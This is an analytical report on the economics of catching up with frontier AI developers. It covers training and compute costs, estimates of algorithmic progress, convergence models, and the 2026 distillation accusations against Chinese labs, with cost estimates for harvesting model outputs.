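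The disclosure also covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN's post that it would still be true if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Without totals for each model, the disclosure puts a ceiling on the final-run cost of many strong models, but not on the final-run cost of matching those two.

This fits what Anthropic had said before. The company told a writer, whom Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic also said that later models would be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

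### Staff and the whole programme

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of what it spent on computing. Dina reports that $1.1 billion of this was paid in shares, which cost no cash at the time. Staff may be relatively more expensive for a self-funded developer. Researchers accept shares because they expect to sell them, and a state laboratory or a company with a single owner may have nothing similar to offer, so it would have to pay more in cash.

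DeepSeek shows how small a part of the budget wages can be. It had about 150 employees in January 2025, and Patel and colleagues had heard that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If every employee had earned $1.3 million a year, which is surely too high, wages would have totalled about $200 million a year. That is far more than the cost of V3's final run, but only about an eighth of SemiAnalysis' estimate for the servers.

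OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to roughly $34 billion, according to accounts that reached the press and are summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. That implies a computing bill of about $17 billion in 2025, or half of all costs. The $34 billion is more than the cost of a model programme, because it includes serving customers and selling to them. A follower that only wants a capable model for its own use could largely avoid those costs.

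People can also mistake commitments for future years as current spending. According to Rijo, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in November 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but the company will pay this over many years. The way it pays also affects its accounts. When Anthropic buys computing from a cloud provider, it records the expense as the capacity becomes available. It increasingly leases equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that it treats those leases more like investments, spreading their cost over time. Two developers with the same chips can therefore report quite different spending in the same year.

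### How fast each sum has grown

Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues made the standard historical estimate of the cost of final training runs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They counted the electricity and hardware depreciation for each run. On that measure, the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that rate the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

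Total spending on computing has grown faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and more than twenty times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over three years, growth of 2.4-fold a year multiplies a cost by about 14, while fourfold growth multiplies it by 64.

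Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with this, although the comparison is loose because the periods and companies differ. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing needed to train Claude, IT之家 reported. Developers keep the real numbers secret from competitors, so estimates of final-run costs usually start from outsiders' guesses about computing, and recent estimates may therefore be too high. The leaders' extra money has gone largely into experiments, serving customers and capacity for later models. A follower therefore cannot work out its budget from the leaders' final runs, which are too small a part of their spending, or from their total computing bills, which include serving customers that the follower may not have. The most relevant figure is the leaders' spending on research computing, which they rarely publish separately.

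## How fast the cost of a given capability falls, and whom that helps

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Both examples come from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown. Any such pair of costs gives a yearly rate:

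yearly factor = (old cost ÷ new cost)^(1 ÷ years between them).

By this formula, the cost of the image classifier fell about 3.8-fold a year and the cost of GPT-3 about 3.2-fold. Both figures are in dollars, so they reflect cheaper chips as well as better methods. To isolate algorithmic progress, researchers count FLOP instead. They usually count only final training runs, so their rates do not show whether experiments and staff get cheaper too.

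### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The best-known historical estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and separated the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. They estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given quality of prediction about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers only pretraining.

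Ho was also the first author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts the rate at about sixfold a year. It starts from the single capability scale that the researchers had built out of many benchmarks, and assumes that a model's score depends on its computing and its methods:

capability = *k* × log₁₀(FLOP) + *b*.

Here *k* is the number of points gained by using ten times as much computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated *k* from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes. They could then calculate *b* for every other model and see how fast it rose.

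The answer is very sensitive to *k*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose better methods add 7.8 points a year. If ten times the computing adds 10 points, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying the computing by 10^0.78, or about six. If ten times the computing adds only 5 points, the multiple is about 36. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from just 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and they attribute much of their uncertainty to that estimate.

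The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses Epoch AI's estimates of training FLOP and scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index for models from 2023 to 2025. It sets capability levels five points apart on the index and, for each level, fits a line through the models that reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the catch-up rate at that level.

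The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which the author rounded to 60. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Computing needed 3 months later | Computing needed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 | 76% | 33% |
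| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 64% | 17% |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 50% | 6% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 36% | 2% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI counts every saving available to a latecomer, including distillation from models that did not exist when the leader trained its own. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure the gain from better methods for any developer, so the main estimate in their 2025 paper excludes distilled models, although including them changed little. In an appendix they also tried MIRI's approach, which gave a median of about tenfold a year and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold, but they judged it unreliable.

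### How far to trust the highest figure

One critic of MIRI's analysis argued that two models drove the result, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the latter from Elon Musk's xAI. The critic said both developers had used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so whoever reached the same level next would look very efficient by comparison. When the author reran the numbers without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

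The critic's other complaint is more convincing. The rates for individual capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few models can easily distort the results. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computing, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. Errors also push the rate up, because the method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, which favors models whose compute has been underestimated. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks.

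The author checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with roughly a tenth of the training computing, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run. Some of the apparent saving in training has therefore moved to the cost of every later use.

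Prices for running models suggest a slower rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom MIRI cites, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better methods. Because running a model differs from training one, this is only weak evidence against the higher figures.

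MIRI's author also made a testable prediction. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The author expected someone to reach 65 by September 2026 with about a twentieth of that compute. The critic expected it to take about a thirteenth, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so a score of 65 no longer marks the same ability.

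For capabilities that leaders reached a year or more ago, a rate between 6 and 20 fits most of this evidence. Much less is known about capabilities only a few months old, which matter most to a follower near the frontier. MIRI had only two record-holding models at each of the three highest levels for which it could calculate a rate. All of these models were released in August and September 2025, and MIRI gave those levels no weight.

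### Gains that need a large training run

A single yearly rate also doesn't show who can use the improvement. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, dividing a network into experts, as DeepSeek did in V3, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

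The main historical case is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. According to the summary in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a huge part of the progress came in 2017 and 2018, when developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting it saved a lot of computing, a gain that could happen only once.

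Recent experiments on small models found slow progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, written for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model-building recipe and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, a gain of only 1.9-fold a year.

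Patel and Han think the recipes contributed more than this at the frontier, because their main benefit was making very large runs possible. Without them, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory as models grow. Careful data selection, however, may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

A small budget here means about $16, which would buy 10¹⁹ FLOP if 10²⁶ FLOP cost $160 million. DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much as the largest runs in this experiment. Students and hobbyists therefore miss the gains that depend on scale, but a follower with a few million dollars for a final run gets most of them. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the leaders' runs are perhaps ten to thirty times larger than V3's, which leaves limited room for methods that work only at the leaders' scale.

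Better methods shrink the training run that a given capability needs, but some of those methods save less on smaller runs. The cost of matching a two-year-old model may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of matching a recent one.

### The same distance at a higher level

Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers, so Pilz, Heim and Brown separate the access effect from the performance effect. Suppose developer A has a fixed budget of $400 million a year, developer B has $100 million a year, and the cost of any given capability falls by three quarters each year. In year 0, capability X costs $1.6 billion, and neither developer can afford it.

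| Year | Cost of capability X | What A's budget buys, at year 0 costs | What B's budget buys, at year 0 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $400 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $25 million | $25.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

A reaches X in year 1 and B in year 2. By year 3 even a developer with $25 million can train it, which is the access effect. The two right-hand columns show the performance effect. Both developers get further every year on the same money, but B stays one year behind A throughout.

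B falls further behind if A's budget grows and B's does not, even as last year's model gets cheaper. If A doubles its spending every year, B loses another four months each year. Faster progress would slow this, but even with costs falling 20-fold a year, B would still lose more than two months a year.

The example also assumes that A and B know the same methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders don't publish their discoveries, others learn of them through leaks or from employees who change jobs, or make the same discoveries independently.

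Secrecy matters more if methods are now the main source of progress. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, while calling computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar outside estimate, that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If it is right, followers do not yet have some of the methods behind its low FLOP counts.

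Anthropic protects this advantage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

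A follower that has to find the methods for itself needs chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In this model, a follower with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's computing power would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. Labour includes work done by AI, so a leader with stronger unreleased AI models also has an advantage in labour. The exponents are rough guesses, but a follower relying on its own discoveries would still struggle to reach the catch-up rates that MIRI measured, so those rates must owe a good deal to methods and models from elsewhere.

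### When followers catch up

In the example, B stays a year behind forever because A can always buy something better. If there is nothing better to buy, B catches up. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this limit a performance ceiling and cite programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice control that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands and so gains nothing from understanding rare words.

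Even when capability reaches a ceiling, leaders can stay dominant if being first has already brought them customers who find it hard to switch, or profits that pay for larger scale. In direct contests, a slight advantage may be enough. A marginally faster trading program takes the profit, and a law firm needs only to out-argue the other side. These advantages are a problem for a trailing company that hopes to fund its models from sales. They matter less to a state or rich owner that wants a capable model for its own sake, unless it wants the model for a contest such as cyber conflict.

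Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will have much the same effect as a ceiling for AI in general. "Meek" models are those that developers train on small, fixed budgets. The argument uses training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, and a scaling law that relates loss to computing, *C*, in FLOP:

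loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of computing gets the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The follower's spending stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows 3.6-fold a year. For both, each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. In the results below, calculated from the equations, the lag is the time since the leader first had the follower's current loss.

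| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Follower's budget | Gap in loss | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, although the leader ends up spending 200 million times as much. The leader and the follower are both approaching the same minimum loss, so the leader has little left to gain. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap still peaks, but after about ten years.

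The last column shows that the follower falls almost half a year further behind every year, without end, even though the gap in points converges. Someone who only wants a good AI model can be content with that and ignore the lag. But this model supports the argument that followers can stay within a few months of the frontier only if the follower's budget grows too.

Gundlach and colleagues offer mixed evidence. They also modelled a user who runs other people's models on a fixed budget, for whom convergence comes much sooner. Prices support this result. On one harder knowledge test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models at any price. For developers who train their own models, the researchers lacked good data on computing and used the number of parameters instead. The gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing, and they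 call the result inconclusive.

### Whether small differences in loss matter

The convergence model only matters to users if a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, so the score gap between leader and follower widens and then closes. They also considered tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The more answers a task requires, the longer the leader keeps its advantage.

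Small differences in reliability can matter a lot on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it only 5% of the time. The two would look almost equal on a benchmark of short questions, but a customer with long tasks would pay for only the first. Fable 5.2's wide lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's very long tasks fits this pattern.

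In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, endorsed loss as a measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that post-training techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to set shared safety limits, and published the figures for OpenAI's own models.

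Those figures, and those Anthropic gave in reply, show how much pretraining loss does not measure. The table gives the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on a general capability index, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
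| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

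The loss of OpenAI's models, which measures their error in predicting text, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, therefore concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A follower could therefore have matched the leader's loss and still been more than a year of progress behind.

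### A moving target

OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster after February 2026, which would not be expected under smooth diminishing returns. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

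A forum user, gw (2026), explains the drop in *gw's Shortform* by arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the scaling law may have held throughout, and OpenAI scaled up late. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. Both explanations are compatible with the convergence model in the long run. But if the drop is real, a leader with money could still reduce its models' loss a great deal in 2026, so the floor was not yet close enough to protect followers.

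Outsiders cannot use these numbers to test directly whether followers are converging on leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and oaoage reports that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A direct test would require running both groups' pretrained models on the same text, but leaders do not release theirs.

The deeper problem is that the convergence model assumes a fixed goal. A language model trained to predict human text can at best predict it perfectly, so all developers who train for long enough approach the same limit. In reinforcement learning, models train on tasks instead, and developers can keep making those tasks harder. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their convergence model applies once AI systems learn from self-generated data. They add that in competitive games, a player whose computing power grows exponentially may keep pulling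 away from its rival, at least until both approach perfect play.

New sources of progress don't automatically favour the leaders. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to move cheaply from V3 to R1 while the method was still new. As long as each new source of progress is cheap at first, a follower that quickly finds out what the leaders have done can stay close without waiting for diminishing returns.

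## What followers save by learning from leaders

Each way of learning from a leader saves a follower a different part of the programme cost. Published methods and the news that something works save it from running some experiments. Downloaded weights save it from doing its own pretraining, and training on a leader's outputs saves much of the post-training work.

### Methods, weights and news

Most of the pretraining innovations behind DeepSeek's V3 came from other people's papers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 such innovations used in V3 and Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 listed for V3, and its true share is probably lower, because developers cite their own work more readily than other people's. The leaders now publish much less than they did, but followers also learn from one another.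 For example, Moonshot published a technical report in March 2026 on a method it later used in Kimi K3.

Knowing that something works can help a follower even when the leader keeps the method secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and DeepSeek had R1 ready 130 days later. At most, such knowledge could save a follower all of the exploration. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a follower that needed no experiments could have matched those runs for about a tenth of the money. Z.ai and MiniMax spent a large share of their research computing on work other than final runs, which suggests that real followers save much less. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether followers need fewer experiments.

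Followers save the most at once by downloading a trained model's weights. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5% of the two models' combined training cost, so a follower that started from V3's weights could have attempted the same step without paying the other 95%. According to 佘, the founder of Cursor, which makes programming tools, called Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 the strongest base model in the company's tests. This saving shrinks as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Maier reports that Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and gave it substantially more reinforcement learning, but Moonshot did not disclose how much computing that took. More importantly, nobody can download the leaders' best models, so a follower that wants those capabilities has to work from the models' outputs.

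### How distillation works

Distillation needs a "teacher", usually the stronger model, and a "student". In the original form, the follower has the teacher's weights and can see its probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position both assign a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". Ordinary training tells the student only that the next word was "mat". The teacher might give "mat" 60%, "rug" 20% and "sofa" 10%, which also tells the student that the last two would have been reasonable. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's, the quantities that training reduces are:

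ordinary loss = −log *q*(actual next token)

distillation loss = −Σ *p*(*a*) × log *q*(*a*), summed over every possible token *a*.

The second is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeats this for billions of tokens.

Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so the follower doesn't get most of the teacher's probabilities. Instead, it writes a large set of tasks and sends them to the teacher. It discards the bad answers, checking them with software where it can, and trains the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Each answer contains only the chosen token at each position, without the probabilities of the alternatives, so the student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

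Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to judge attempts at them, and a follower can also use a strong teacher model to provide both. The student then learns from its own attempts and can find solutions the teacher would not have written.

### What a student picks up

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training on its text reproduced its confident style but not its factual accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but automatic tests showed that the training had barely improved them on tasks the copied answers did not cover. Using a better base model helped far more than adding more copied answers.

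DeepSeek had much better results in January 2025, when it distilled R1 into six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1's own training pipeline. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, the model solved only 47%.

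The two results probably differ because R1's answers included the reasoning steps, which a student model can reuse on other problems, while ordinary chat answers gave only the conclusion. A leader's written reasoning is therefore more useful to a follower than its final answers.

Specialist knowledge transferred poorly to R1's smallest student, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 83.9% on a standard set of mathematics problems, not far behind R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and guessing would have earned 25%. A few hundred thousand examples cover only a small part of the knowledge in a large model, and a small student has little room to store it. A follower therefore still needs a large, well-pretrained base model of its own, or somebody else's weights.

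### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to a teacher model's probabilities reduces the compute needed for pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training compute was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well, because a student with enough data can learn more from the text than from the teacher's imperfect predictions.

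A stronger teacher model produced a better student only up to a point, after which the student got worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. A stronger teacher provided better targets, but its probabilities were harder for the student to reproduce, and eventually this difficulty outweighed the benefit. The gap depends on how well each model learns, which size only partly determines.

The cost of distillation depends on who pays for the teacher. Reading a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it, so roughly

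FLOP = 6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens.

Distilling from a teacher model three times the student's size doubles the cost of training the student. If a developer must also train the teacher and will use it for only this one student, ordinary training is always the better choice. A follower does not have to train the teacher, because the leader already has. However, it can get full probabilities only from open-weight teachers, which trail the leaders' models. Busbridge and colleagues measured prediction loss in fairly small models, so their thresholds are weak evidence about the reasoning and programming skills that followers mainly want from the leaders.

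### What 13 million exchanges would cost

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service by training on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

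Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so their cost has to rest on assumptions. In early 2026 it charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for its mid-sized Sonnet models, and $5 and $25 for the larger Opus models. The cost of 13 million exchanges is then

13 million × (tokens read × price + tokens written × price).

| Assumed length of each exchange | At Sonnet prices | At Opus prices |
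|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens read, 1,000 written | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 5,000 read, 2,000 written | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| 30,000 read, 3,000 written | $1.8 million | $2.9 million |
| 100,000 read, 5,000 written | $4.9 million | $8.1 million |

The last row is probably too high, because long programming sessions send the same text repeatedly and Anthropic charges less for repeated text. Even $8.1 million would be under 6% of MiniMax's $141 million yearly budget for research computing, and the lower estimates are under 1%. Buying the same material elsewhere would cost far more. For example, paying engineers $10 per worked example to write 13 million of them would cost $130 million.

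At the same prices, copying a whole pretraining corpus would make no financial sense. Having a Sonnet model write V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would cost about $220 million, roughly forty times the cost of V3's final training run. At 2,000 tokens an answer, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of V3's corpus. That is a lot for post-training, since DeepSeek's distilled models needed only 800,000 examples, but it cannot replace pretraining.

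Copying can also begin soon after a release. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

### The accusations and defences of 2026

Just before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, which it said had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave a count for Alibaba that was several times higher.

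| Developer | Period | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
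| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The table cannot show exactly how fast the practice grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. Alibaba's exchanges would have cost between $5 million and $94 million at Opus prices and the lengths assumed above. Beyond direct imitation, Z.ai used Claude to judge its own models' outputs and to filter training data, and Alibaba used it to help build tasks for reinforcement learning.

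In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable in developing Kimi K3. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

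Over the same months, Anthropic improved the software that detects requests meant for distillation, began asking suspicious customers to prove their identity, and had Claude return a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In its own experiments, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. Anthropic has not published those experiments in detail. It also competes with the accused companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, so it has reasons to rate the effect highly.

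The companies' behaviour is better evidence, since they would presumably have stopped sending millions of requests if the answers had been useless. By contrast, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance is not among the developers Anthropic named in September.

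Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters in July that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reported that Moonshot had put the combined effect of these changes at about 2.5 times K2's efficiency. Huang also said that a new training method got as much out of 20 trillion tokens as older methods got out of 40 trillion. Moonshot had a large financial stake in being believed, since it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $31.5 billion and preparing to list its shares.

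*新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked Moonshot's K3 because open weights reduce what leaders can earn, but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of published evidence, and some to K3's technical innovations. Tian Feng, who formerly ran a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the earlier charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but Anthropic objects only to distilling somebody else's model without permission. It says the leading developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

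Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, argued that K3 came out too soon after Fable to have been distilled from it. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia dated Fable to 1 July and K3 to 15 July and joked that distilling and training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Fable 5 actually came out five weeks before K3, which is still too short to pretrain a model of K3's size but may be long enough to add a leader's answers to the last stage of post-training. The timing also doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from older models. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests on to Claude and kept some of the answers for training, and that the vast majority of those requests went to Opus models.

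Both explanations could be true of Moonshot, because a better architecture makes pretraining cheaper, while a leader's outputs mostly improve the training that comes after it. EconoTimes notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

The months after the defences tightened offered a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. For more than two months they released little of note, mostly fast, cheap versions rather than their largest models. 佘 says many people took this as a sign that the accusations were right. Then Moonshot's K3.1 Pro arrived on 24 October, closer to the public frontier by Raschka's measure than K3 had been. 佘 considers it the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. It does refute that extreme claim, but Moonshot has not described its training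 data and may still have used the exchanges it collected before August. A model that Moonshot trains entirely after the crackdown would be a better test.

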